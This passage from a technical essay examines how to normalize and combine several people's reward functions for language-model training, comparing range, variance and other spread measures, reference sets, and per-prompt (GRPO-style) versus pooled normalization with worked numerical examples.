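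Now suppose two people rank x above y and y above z, and the third ranks z above x and x above y. The split is two to one between x and z and also between y and z, so both pairs tie. Since x and y both tie with z, they must tie with each other. But all three people prefer x to y, so the Pareto condition requires x to beat y, which is a contradiction.

Utilities don't help, even though they contain more information than rankings. A person's preferences between gambles can show that they care more about the gap between x and y than about the gap between y and z, but this takes at least three alternatives. When there are only two, anyone who prefers x wants the highest possible chance of getting x, so their choices between gambles don't show how strong the preference is. The two independence conditions force the rule to treat every comparison as if it involved only two alternatives.

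One solution is to allow the group's preferences to be circular and have the group choose a lottery. Brandl and Brandt describe 100 delegates whose majority votes over budget proposals go in a circle. Their rule finds a mixture of the proposals that no other mixture beats: one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. For the three people above, it would give each alternative a probability of one third. A lottery suits a language model quite well because the model already samples its responses. But Brandl and Brandt have to assume that people judge a lottery only by how often it gives them the better alternative, so strength of preference doesn't count. A developer who wants it to count has to weaken one of the independence conditions.

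### What each condition leads to

Peitler and Schlag weaken each condition as little as they can. They use the idea of a comparable alternative. An alternative a is comparable to a set B if, for each person, some lottery over B is exactly as good as a. The lottery can be a different one for each person. When B is finite, this means that

$$\min_{b \in B} u_i(b) \;\le\; u_i(a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B} u_i(b) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

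In other words, adding a comparable alternative doesn't stretch anybody's range.

The first theorem keeps IIA in full and weakens menu independence, so that only the removal of comparable alternatives must leave the remaining ranking unchanged. The only rule that satisfies these two conditions along with rationality, anonymity and the strong Pareto condition is to add up utilities after range-normalizing them over the menu. The second theorem keeps menu independence in full and weakens IIA, so that only opinions about comparable alternatives outside the menu must have no effect. The only rule is then to range-normalize over the whole setting before adding up utilities. So a developer who accepts the other requirements and insists on one of the independence conditions in full has also chosen the reference set.

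The proof begins with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It states that if each person's preferences and the group's preferences are rational, and the group is indifferent whenever every person is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag find them by imagining one extra alternative for each person, called a polar alternative, which is the best for that person and the worst for everybody else.

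If the menu contains only polar alternatives, swapping Ana's and Ben's preferences has the same effect as swapping the labels on their two favourites. The rule doesn't depend on who holds which preferences, and Peitler and Schlag show that in this case it can't depend on the labels either. So the group must be indifferent between the polar alternatives.

Now put the original menu back. Choose each polar alternative so that its owner likes it exactly as much as their best original alternative and everybody else likes it exactly as much as their worst. The original alternatives then don't stretch anyone's range, so adding them can't disturb the tie. Person i's polar alternative, p_i, differs from person j's, p_j, only in who gets their best and who gets their worst. With weights w and ranges s, the tie means that

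$$W(p_i) - W(p_j) = w_i s_i - w_j s_j = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{s_j}{s_i}$$

where W is the group's utility. If Ana's rewards on the menu run from 0 to 4 and Ben's from 0 to 1, Ben's weight must be four times Ana's. Finally, remove the polar alternatives. They are comparable too, so the weights stay, and IIA ensures that the answer is the same even if no such alternatives existed in the first place. The proof of the second theorem is nearly identical. It applies the argument to the whole setting, and menu independence carries the result over to every smaller menu.

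The proof needs spare alternatives for these roles, so Peitler and Schlag assume that the setting contains at least 2n + 4 alternatives for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also fit, including one that sometimes gives extra weight to people who rate many alternatives highly. If the setting includes every possible text, it is large enough for any number of users. But with ten users, other rules fit whenever there are fewer than 21 alternatives. A developer who counts only eight sampled responses as possible is far below that threshold, so the theorems don't single out range normalization.

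They don't support variance normalization in any case, because a comparable alternative can change a variance. Suppose Ana values x at 1 and y at 0, while Ben values x at 0 and y at 1. The two responses tie. Now add a response v that Ana values at 0.5 and Ben at 0. Nobody would choose v, because x dominates it. Both ranges are still 1, so range normalization preserves the tie. But Ana's standard deviation is now 0.41 and Ben's is 0.47. Variance normalization therefore gives them weights of 2.45 and 2.12, and x wins.

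The second theorem also fits the broad account, which is equivalent to range normalization with policies as the alternatives. The broad account satisfies menu independence but not IIA, because Ana's views on responses to one prompt affect her weight on every other prompt.

### Comparable and redundant alternatives

Dhillon and Mertens had earlier derived range normalization over the whole setting using a weaker version of IIA that covers only redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other alternatives. A comparable alternative also needs a suitable lottery for each person, but the lottery can differ from person to person.

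*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of an alternative that can be comparable to others without being redundant. One person values f at 1 and g at 0, a second values f at 0 and g at 1, and both value h at α, which is between 0 and 1. Alternative h is comparable to f and g for every such α, because each person can find a lottery between f and g that is worth α to them. But it is redundant only if α is 1/2, when a coin toss between f and g is as good as h for both people. If α is 0.9, the first person needs a 90% chance of f and the second a 90% chance of g, and no lottery offers both.

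Brandl uses this example to argue that binary IIA is too strong. The first person prefers f to h and h to g for every α, and the second has the reverse order, so under binary IIA the group's ranking can't depend on α. But it seems reasonable for h to come last when α is near 0, since neither person gets much from it, and first when α is near 1, since both like it almost as much as their favorite. Adding the range-normalized utilities gives f and g a score of 1 each and h a score of 2α, so h wins when α is above 1/2.

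Peitler and Schlag show that a condition that covers only redundant alternatives, combined with their other axioms, would allow additional rules. Under one such rule, the developer finds the lottery that maximizes the product of everybody's normalized utilities after adding 1 to each, and uses the factors in that product as extra weights. With the two people above and only f and g available, the best lottery is a coin toss, both factors are 1.5, and f and g tie. If there is also a response that the first person values at 0.9 and the second at 0.6, that response has the largest product, 1.9 × 1.6. The first person then gets an extra weight of 1.9 and the second 1.6, so f beats g. The new response is comparable but not redundant, so a condition on redundant alternatives does not prevent this.

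Dhillon and Mertens rule out such cases with further axioms, including one on continuity. Brandl adapts their condition to people who also disagree about probabilities, and derives a rule that averages these people's probabilities and adds their range-normalized utilities. The argument for it is that a group should trade people's utilities off against each other in the same way whatever their preferences are.

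### Is it a fault?

Arrow considered the influence of other alternatives a defect, but Pearce disagrees. In his example of the five children, we can tell how little one toy matters compared with a life only by looking at alternatives outside the menu. In *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), Pearce calls Arrow's requirement that every ethical method of combining preferences satisfy IIA "an unfortunate idea". He attributes it to logical positivism's influence on the economics of the time, which he thinks also left economists without a fully developed language for richer information about utility.

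Pearce's example is a strong argument against IIA as a universal requirement, but a weaker one for letting any particular alternative count. Death belongs in the comparison because it helps us judge how much a toy matters. In Brandl and Brandt's example, it's less clear that a stronger dislike of c is evidence of how much the first person cares about a and b. Range normalization uses the same formula in both cases, and treats every increase in someone's range as evidence that their other preferences are weaker.

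Peitler and Schlag agree with Pearce on IIA, but they don't want planners to handpick the relevant alternatives for each decision. They recommend allowing only two sets, the menu and the full setting. They think the menu suits bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties could agree to, and the full setting suits public policy.

This restriction may be less strict than it sounds, because somebody still has to decide what is possible. One of Peitler and Schlag's examples can be adapted to show this. A monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If the government allows different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. If it doesn't, everybody pays $30. Moving to a single price reduces the students' total benefit, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000.

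Peitler and Schlag count every price from the production cost upwards as possible, and the cost in this example is zero. Students could then gain at most $40,000, and adults $245,000. A single price lowers the students' score by 7,500/40,000, or 0.19, and raises the adults' by 18,750/245,000, or 0.08, so charging the groups different prices is better. But suppose a planner argues that no firm would ever charge adults less than $30. Adults could then gain at most $80,000, and the single price raises their score by 0.23, so the single price is now better, although neither the two policies nor anyone's preferences have changed. If the planner had looked only at the two policies on the menu, each group would have scored 1 for the policy it preferred, and the policies would have tied.

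A developer has at least as much freedom as this planner. If they want Ana to count for less, they can include a response that she finds appalling and Ben finds merely poor, and describe it as something the model could have written. The best protection is probably to write down which responses count as possible before computing anybody's weight.

### Leaving out dominated alternatives

Gonczarowski and Segev's rule measures ranges only over the Pareto frontier, which answers Arrow's objection for dominated alternatives. In Brandl and Brandt's example, c is never on the frontier, so it can't affect the choice between a and b. Gonczarowski and Segev derive the rule from six axioms, including a version of IIA for differences in scores and a requirement that copying the whole population leaves those differences unchanged. The axioms determine the numbers except for a single unit of measurement,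 which is the same in all cases.

The rule has drawbacks, though. Gonczarowski and Segev have to exclude cases in which somebody is indifferent between all the alternatives on the frontier, since that person's range would be zero. They reply that such a person plays no real part in the conflict. A comparable alternative can also change people's weights by dominating another one and removing it from the frontier, so the rule doesn't satisfy the weakened menu independence in Peitler and Schlag's first theorem.

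The larger problem with dropping dominated alternatives is that they sometimes contain the information Pearce wanted to use. In his example, the alternatives in which one of the first four children dies are on the frontier, because the surviving children each get 1,001 toys, one more than under y. The frontier rule therefore includes these deaths in the normalization, and y wins. If the survivors instead got only what they would get under y, then y would dominate all of these alternatives. Only x and y would remain, and x would win. Normalizing over the full setting would still favour y.

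## Choosing the measure of spread and the weight of each response

After selecting the responses, the developer must choose a measure of spread and how much weight each response gets in it. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to rank lists of items, rescales each objective by its lowest and highest scores in the sampled group. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026), on reading text from documents, divides each of four rewards by its standard deviation within the group. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) normalizes only the combined reward, so that the separate rewards keep their original weights.

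### Four measures

Let p_a be the weight of response a in D, with all the weights adding up to 1. Besides the range and the standard deviation, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between two responses drawn at random, and the mean absolute deviation from the median, or median deviation for short:

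$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\sum_a p_a\,\big(u(a)-\bar u\big)^2}$$

$$\text{mean absolute difference} = \sum_{a,b} p_a p_b\,|u(a)-u(b)| \qquad \text{median deviation} = \sum_a p_a\,|u(a)-\mathrm{med}(u)|$$

Here ū is the weighted mean. Only the range ignores the weights, as long as they are above zero.

Ana values x, y and z at 1, 0 and −1, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. If the three responses have equal weights, Ben gets twice Ana's weight under every measure of spread. Adding either a new response m, which Ana values at 0 and Ben at 1, or a second copy of z does not extend either person's range.

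| Ben's weight as a multiple of Ana's | x, y, z | With m added | With a second z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1.71 | 2.35 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 1.71 | 2.33 |
| Median deviation | 2 | 1.33 | 3 |

A new response within about one standard deviation of a person's mean lowers that person's standard deviation and raises their weight, and a response further out does the opposite. Response m is within this range for Ana, whose mean is 0, so it lowers her standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.71, while Ben's hardly changes.

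A duplicate can change which response wins. Suppose the developer uses the same weights for another pair of responses, where Ana prefers one by 1.1 and Ben prefers the other by 0.5. Ana's choice wins by 1.1 to 1.0 if Ben's weight is twice hers, but Ben's wins by 1.17 to 1.1 if his weight is 2.35 times hers.

An online essay, *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, uses "cloning indifference" for the requirement that adding a copy of an option should change nothing if everybody values the copy the same as the original. Of the four measures, only the range meets this requirement. MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which two theories both have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two copies share the original's weight. If both copies of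 z together get a weight of 1/3, Ben's weight returns to twice Ana's.

Merging copies of a response works well when the duplication comes only from how the reference set D was described. But a sampled response can also appear twice because the model writes it often. A developer who wants D to reflect what users will read should count both copies. If D is meant to be a list of distinct answers, the developer should merge them, and must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as the same.

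To see how much the weight of z matters, let it be p and let x and y share the rest equally. Under variance normalization,

$$\frac{w_{\text{Ben}}}{w_{\text{Ana}}} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(u_{\text{Ana}})}{\mathrm{sd}(u_{\text{Ben}})} = \sqrt{1+9p}$$

The ratio is 1 when p is 0, 1.38 when p is 0.1, and 2.35 when p is 0.5. Under range normalization, it is 1 when p is 0 and 2 for every positive p. So a developer who uses the range doesn't have to estimate how common z is, but a response the model writes once in a million samples counts as much as one it writes half the time.

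### How many responses to sample

The range also depends on sample size. Suppose Cara's rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while Dan gives 5% of responses a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. Dan's range is 1 if a sample contains both rewards and 0 otherwise, so his expected range over n responses is 1 − 0.95ⁿ − 0.05ⁿ.

| Responses sampled | Cara's expected range | Dan's expected range | Ratio |
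|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.40 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.00 | 6.5 |

If the developer normalizes by expected range, Dan's weight is 7.7 times Cara's with ten samples and 5.0 times with a hundred. With still larger samples, the ratio rises again and never settles, because Cara's range keeps growing while Dan's can't exceed 1. The ratio of their true standard deviations, 1 for Cara and 0.22 for Dan, is about 4.6 however many responses the developer samples.

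*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines rewards like these. It rescales each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, then adds the 0-or-1 scores from a checklist to the continuous scores from a reward model.

Standard deviations measured on small samples are biased. Dan gives 0 to all ten responses in about 60% of samples, so his standard deviation in those samples is 0. If the developer computes a standard deviation for each sample of ten and averages the results, Cara's average is about 7.1 times Dan's instead of 4.6 times. It's better to average the variances and then take the square root. On average, a sample's variance is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, but this factor is the same for both people, so it cancels out in the ratio.

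### Bipolar and Outlier preferences

The best-known objection to range normalization concerns two kinds of preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a moral theory "Bipolar" if it divides options into two clusters, good and bad, with little difference in value within each. Under an "Outlier" theory, most options are about equally good, apart from a few superb ones and a few terrible ones. People's reward functions can have either shape.

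Suppose two users each score the same 100 equally weighted responses. The Bipolar user gives 1 to half and 0 to the other half. The Outlier user gives 1 to one response, 0 to another and about 0.5 to the remaining 98.

| Measure | Bipolar user's spread | Outlier user's spread | Outlier user's weight as a multiple of Bipolar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.071 | 7.1 |
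| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.020 | 25 |
| Median deviation | 0.5 | 0.010 | 50 |

Range normalization gives the Bipolar and Outlier users equal weights but not equal influence over typical choices. If we draw two responses at random, the Bipolar user has a full-range preference between them about half the time. The Outlier user has a substantial preference about 4% of the time, and it is usually half that size.

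Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. After range normalization, a lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. So Sophie should let her family die, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%. Similarly, one absolutist among a hundred users could prevent any lie that benefits each of the others by less than about a hundredth of their range.

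A defender of range normalization could reply that the scale describes the absolutist correctly if they really do find every lie as bad as anything could be. But this reply is about how utilities compare, and it does little to show that the result is fair.

The other three measures all give the Outlier user more weight, but how much more varies widely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that variance and the mean absolute difference are similar in the cases they draw, and say we can't tell by intuition which of the three measures is right. The differences grow when extremes are rarer, as in the table. Giving one user 50 times another's weight would need a good defence.

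Some proposals fail a simpler test, which is to give equal weight to users whose reward functions are mirror images. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* compares letting each voter spread a total utility of 1 over the alternatives to giving everyone one vote and an equal say. If everybody's worst alternative is set to 0, this unit-sum method equalizes the distance between the mean and the minimum. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalize the distance between the maximum and the mean instead. Suppose one user likes 99 responses equally and hates the hundredth, while another likes one response and dislikes the other 99 equally. Their reward functions are mirror images, but equalizing the distance between the maximum and the mean gives the first user 99 times as much weight as the other, and the unit-sum method does the opposite. Adding a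 second copy of z also changes the weights under the unit-sum method, lowering Ben's from 2 times Ana's to 1.5 times, whereas under variance normalization the copy raises Ben's relative weight.

Normalizing by variance doesn't solve the problem of a single terrible option. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, imagines ten theories that assign values to ten options, with the same option worst on all of them. On five of the theories, the worst option is about 10 times as far below the best as the second-worst option is, and on the other five it is about 10 billion times as far. Variance and range normalization both give each of the second five theories roughly a billionth of the weight of each of the first five, so the second five have almost no influence on the choice among the nine reasonable options.

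Giving the terrible option less weight reduces its effect on some measures of spread. If it has a small weight p and lies a distance t from all the other responses, it adds about t√p to the standard deviation and tp to the median deviation. Cutting p from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 therefore divides its effect on the standard deviation by about 10 and its effect on the median deviation by 100, but leaves the range unchanged.

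Tarsney thinks this sensitivity counts strongly against normalizing over a single menu but may be harmless when D contains all possible options. With all possible options, though, the variance may not exist, because rare values can be so extreme that the average squared distance from the mean is infinite. But many unbounded functions have a finite variance even though their range is infinite, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, and Cara's function is one of them.

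### Distance from indifference

The positive case for variance is based on equal say, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define precisely in two ways. One measures a person's influence by how far their reward function is from indifference, because a person who is indifferent between all the responses has no influence on the sum.

With n responses, we can plot a reward function as a point with n coordinates, one for each response. The functions that give every response the same value form a diagonal line. The point on that line nearest to Ana's function gives every response her mean, so her distance from indifference is

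$$\sqrt{\sum_a \big(u(a)-\bar u\big)^2} \;=\; \sqrt{n}\;\,\mathrm{sd}(u)$$

In an example from the paper, a theory values two options at −4 and 1. The mean is −1.5, the distance is √12.5 ≈ 3.54, and the usual standard deviation is 2.5. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the distance equals the standard deviation, which omits a factor of √n. The omission is harmless on a single set of responses because every distance contains the same factor.

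Distance from indifference is √n times the standard deviation, so the two measures can give different weights when the developer averages over sets of different sizes. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the developer has sampled 100 responses to the first and 4 to the second. Ana's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and Ben's have 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Their expected standard deviations are both 0.5, so equalizing standard deviation gives them equal weights. But their expected distances are 5 and 1, so equalizing distance would give Ben five times Ana's weight, only because the developer sampled more responses to the prompt she cares about. The argument from distance therefore supports the standard deviation only if the set has a fixed size or the developer divides the distance by √n, and the idea of distance from indifference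 gives no reason to divide.

The argument also depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. It would support the median deviation if distance were the sum of the differences along each coordinate, and the range if distance were the largest single difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously right, but they defend it as the only distance that treats all directions in the space equally. A direction here is a combination of responses, and it's hard to see why fairness between people should depend on treating all such combinations equally.

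### The value of an extra vote

The other argument for variance does better on this point because it starts from what people can gain from influence. In voting theory, a person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result if every combination of other people's votes is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what happens when a theory, or here a person, gets a tiny extra weight, ε.

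Suppose Ana prefers a to b by d. The extra weight changes the group's choice only if b was ahead by less than about εd. If f is the probability density of the group's difference at zero, which measures how likely a near-tie is, then

$$P(\text{Ana changes the result}) \approx f\,\varepsilon\,d, \qquad \text{her expected gain} \approx f\,\varepsilon\,d^2$$

A preference twice as strong is twice as likely to change the result, and the change is worth twice as much to the person who holds it. Her chance of changing the result is therefore proportional to the difference between the rewards she assigns to the two responses, and her expected gain is proportional to the square of that difference. The average squared difference between two random responses is twice the variance, so equalizing everyone's expected gain over all pairs of responses means equalizing the variance of their rewards. Equalizing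 everyone's chance of deciding means equalizing the mean absolute difference instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the gain, since getting one's way matters more when more is at stake.

That seems reasonable, but they measure the gain in units that come from the normalization itself. The proof therefore shows that variance normalization is consistent with the definition of an equal vote that those units imply, but it can't show that Ana's and Ben's gains are equally large in any other sense.

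*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses this argument to choose weights for cooperation between distant agents, and says the argument needs "relatively strong ignorance assumptions". It also divides utilities by their variance instead of their standard deviation. This makes no difference in its example, because the two players have the same variance. In general, though, the normalized utilities would still depend on the arbitrary unit, because multiplying someone's utilities by 10 would divide their normalized utilities by 10.

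### When people disagree about the weights

Neither argument determines how heavily the developer should weight z. The distance argument weights all responses equally. We could allow unequal weights by multiplying each squared difference by p_a, but Ben's weight would then be √(1 + 9p) times Ana's for any p the developer chose. Ana has a reason to call z so unlikely that it hardly counts, and Ben has a reason to call it common, so either could fully accept the argument for variance and still reject the other's weights.

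The voting argument seems more promising because it gives a reason to count pairs more when they are more often nearly tied. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rule out such differences between pairs by assuming that every option has the same prospects before we know anything about the group's preferences. Without that assumption, f differs from pair to pair, and each squared difference should count in proportion to how likely that pair is to be nearly tied.

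This changes the answer for Ana and Ben. Both prefer y to z, so if the rest of the group agrees, z will never come close to winning. Only the choice between x and y can then be close. Ana and Ben each have a difference of 1 between those two, so their weights are equal and x and y tie. The voting argument would in effect remove z from the reference set.

A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* also objects to treating all alternatives alike, because some outcomes are more achievable than others. But weighting pairs by how close they are is circular, because which pairs are close depends on people's weights, which the developer is still trying to calculate. Someone also has to estimate how the rest of the group will judge each response.

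The proof also assumes that an option's chance of being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. This assumption fails for language models, because responses to a question about recipes are never available alongside responses to a question about medicine.

Therefore, if people have already agreed on the weights, both arguments give some reason to use the standard deviation, and the voting argument is the better one. Neither argument can resolve a disagreement about the weights, though. Using the range avoids part of that disagreement, since people need to agree only on which responses are in the set. But each inclusion then matters more, because even the rarest response can change everyone's scale.

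### Which measure is safer

Range normalization is safer for a short, fixed list of responses that people have read and agreed on, especially if nobody can say how common each response should be. Duplicates don't affect the range, and those people can check the best and worst responses. Range normalization is a poor choice when the developer samples different numbers of responses for different prompts, or when a reward model's most extreme scores come from strange texts that no annotator compared.

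For sampled responses, variance is usually safer, provided the developer fixes the weights and the rule for merging duplicates in advance. Variance also gives people less reason to exaggerate. Under range normalization, if Ben reports 0 for z instead of 0.5, his range stays at 1, so he can push the group further from z without reducing his weight. Under variance normalization, the same change raises his standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.47 and lowers his weight by 13%.

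The mean absolute difference is a sensible alternative when the variance is dominated by a few huge values that the developer doesn't trust. The median deviation is harder to recommend, because it gives so much weight to people who are nearly indifferent between most responses.

With any of these measures, a minimum spread would stop a nearly indifferent person from getting an enormous weight. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* sets a minimum like this for the standard deviation of its combined reward, based on the spread of a score that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A minimum for each person's spread is harder to justify, because it would be in the arbitrary units of their raw reward function.

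## Choosing the prompts: one scale per prompt or one for all

Ana's rewards may vary widely across responses to one prompt and hardly at all across responses to another. The developer can measure her spread separately on each prompt, which gives her a different weight each time, or once over many prompts, which gives her a single weight that depends on the mix of prompts. Training code for language models uses both methods, mostly because they affect how quickly and stably a model learns. Those reasons don't necessarily apply when the goal is fairness between people.

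### One scale per prompt

The most familiar example of per-prompt normalization is GRPO, which takes the rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. A developer can do this separately for each person's rewards and then add the results. Each person's scores then have a variance of 1 on every prompt, so the method treats everyone as having the same stake in every prompt, whether it is about end-of-life care or the layout of a recipe.

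The division also changes how much each prompt counts for one person, which is easiest to see when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose the model samples G responses, and Ana accepts k of them and rejects the rest. The standard deviation of her rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that GRPO's update on such a prompt is a direction, away from the rejected responses and towards the accepted ones, multiplied by exactly σ. Without the division by σ, the multiplier would be σ².

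With eight responses, a prompt on which Ana accepts four has a multiplier of 0.50 with division by the standard deviation and 0.25 without it. A prompt on which she accepts only one has a multiplier of 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it. The division therefore raises the second prompt's multiplier from 44% of the first's to 66%. Bay and Yearick calculate the same effect for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. In the limit of large groups, the easiest and hardest problems provide 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

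Critics call this a difficulty bias. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a very easy or very hard prompt can have a small standard deviation, and dividing by a small number can make training unstable. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") solves this problem by only subtracting the mean. For a person's reward function, a prompt is "easy" if that person likes almost every response and "hard" if they like almost none.

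With rewards of 0 and 1, the bias is bounded. In a group of eight responses whose rewards aren't all the same, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by σ boosts one prompt at most about 1.5 times as much as another. With learned reward functions, σ has no such lower bound, so the bias can be larger.

### The size of the group

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as the GDPO example showed. With a third response, the scores also show where the middle reward lies between the other two. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. In general, the normalized scores of G responses retain G − 2 numbers about relative size. However large the group is, normalization removes the overall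 scale, which would show how much the whole prompt matters to Ana.

Larger groups can also have irregular effects. Gao and colleagues study rewards that depend on the rest of the group, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses. With one such bonus, they calculated how much probability a model would give to the best answer once training had settled:

| Responses per group | Without division | With division |
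|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

As the group grows, the probability falls steadily without the division, but falls, rises and falls again with it. Gao and colleagues found no formula for the case with the division. When they trained a nine-billion-parameter model on groups of four and eight, the probability ended within 0.01 of both predictions.

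For ordinary rewards of 0 and 1, where each response has its own score, the effect of group size is more regular, and the main problem is unanimous groups. Dan, from the earlier example, gives 5% of responses a reward of 1 and the rest 0. If p is the share of responses someone accepts, the probability that a group contains no disagreement is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In groups of eight, Dan gives every response the same reward about 66% of the time. Someone who accepts half of all responses does so less than 1% of the time. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the person has no influence on that prompt. So per-prompt normalization equalizes people's variance in every group where they have a preference, but it doesn't equalize their influence over a whole training run.

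Averaged over all possible groups of eight, σ is 0.12 for Dan and 0.46 for the person who accepts half. Dan's multiplier therefore averages about a quarter of the other person's, compared with 44% in very large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that Dan would need groups of 69 to get within 5% of his large-group average, while the other person would need 11. A developer who samples the same number of responses for everybody therefore gives less influence to people who are hard to please.

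In the training runs of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, prompts labeled "unlearnable" contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When they did contribute, the division multiplied their rewards by 2.84 on average, versus 2.43 for easy prompts. This 17% boost was small compared with the loss from unanimous groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division rescales the bias in the advantages caused by leaving those groups out, but does not remove it.

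A learned reward function rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score. If Dan would reject all eight responses, for example, his reward function might score them between 0.01 and 0.02. Those small differences may just be errors in the fit, but per-prompt normalization stretches them until they count as much as the differences on a prompt where Dan has a strong preference. A developer who uses it therefore needs a rule for groups of responses with nearly equal scores, such as dropping Dan's rewards on a prompt when their spread is below the reward function's typical error.

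### Which differences one scale should measure

Pooled normalization gives Ana a single weight for all prompts. The obvious way to find it is to take all her rewards on all prompts and compute one standard deviation. But that number mixes two kinds of variation. If P(k) is the share of prompt k in the reference distribution, the variance of person i's rewards splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(u_i) = \underbrace{\sum_k P(k)\,\mathrm{Var}_k(u_i)}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\sum_k P(k)\,(\bar u_{ik} - \bar u_i)^2}_{\text{between prompt means}}$$

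Here Var_k is the variance over the responses to prompt k, ū_ik is the person's mean reward on that prompt, and ū_i is their mean over all prompts.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt provide no evidence about the prompt's offset, the constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt. If we add 5 to all of these rewards, the differences that the Bradley–Terry model uses stay the same, so the new reward function fits the comparisons exactly as well as the old one. The offset comes from the network's initial weights and the details of training.

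Adding a constant offset to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change which response is best, and it doesn't directly affect GRPO training. Bay and Yearick show that the offset cancels because the advantages in a group add up to zero. But offsets can still change the standard deviation pooled across prompts, and therefore every prompt's weight.

Suppose half the prompts are on topic P and half on topic Q. Ana's rewards have a standard deviation of 2 within each P prompt and 0.5 within each Q prompt. The average within-prompt variance is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, so her pooled standard deviation is 1.46 and her weight is 0.69. If the fitted function also has a mean of 3 on every P prompt and −3 on every Q prompt, the prompt means have a variance of 9, which raises the total variance to 11.125 and lowers her weight to 0.30. A second fit with every prompt mean at zero could match her choices equally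 well, but it would give her more than twice the weight.

The developer should therefore pool only the first part:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_k P(k)\,\mathrm{Var}_k(u_i)}$$

In practice, this means subtracting Ana's mean on each prompt before computing the standard deviation over all of them.

Other kinds of data could identify the offsets, such as Ana's ratings of responses on an absolute scale or her choices between an answer about her garden and one about her taxes. But there is a good reason to leave the offsets out even then. If she loves every answer about her garden and dislikes every answer about her taxes, the gap between the topics doesn't show which answer she prefers within either topic. Counting the gap would lower her weight because of something the model can't change, as her wish about the number of stars did.

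Batch-wide normalization in training often counts differences between prompts as part of the variance. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as subtracting the mean of all the rewards in a batch of prompts and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes some sense when an automatic checker marks answers right (1) or wrong (0), because the marks mean the same thing on every prompt. If the model succeeds in 90% of attempts on half the problems and 10% on the other half, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the difference in success rates. But when rewards are fitted to comparisons, the part of the variance that comes from differences between prompts is arbitrary. Subtracting each prompt's mean from its rewards doesn't remove that part from the divisor if the divisor is still calculated from the original rewards.

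### The mix of prompts

Once the developer has left out the offsets, Ana's weight still depends on how often each topic appears. Ben's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on both topics, so his weight is always 1. If q is the share of prompts on topic P, Ana's weight is

$$w_{\text{Ana}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4q + 0.25(1-q)}}$$

| Share of prompts on P | Ana's pooled standard deviation | Ana's weight | Her normalized spread on P | Her normalized spread on Q |
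|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 1.26 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.46 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.26 |

Ben's normalized spread is 1 everywhere. Ana's spread is always four times as large on P as on Q, so a pooled scale preserves the fact that P matters more to her. Per-prompt normalization would put 1 in the last two columns, whatever the mix.

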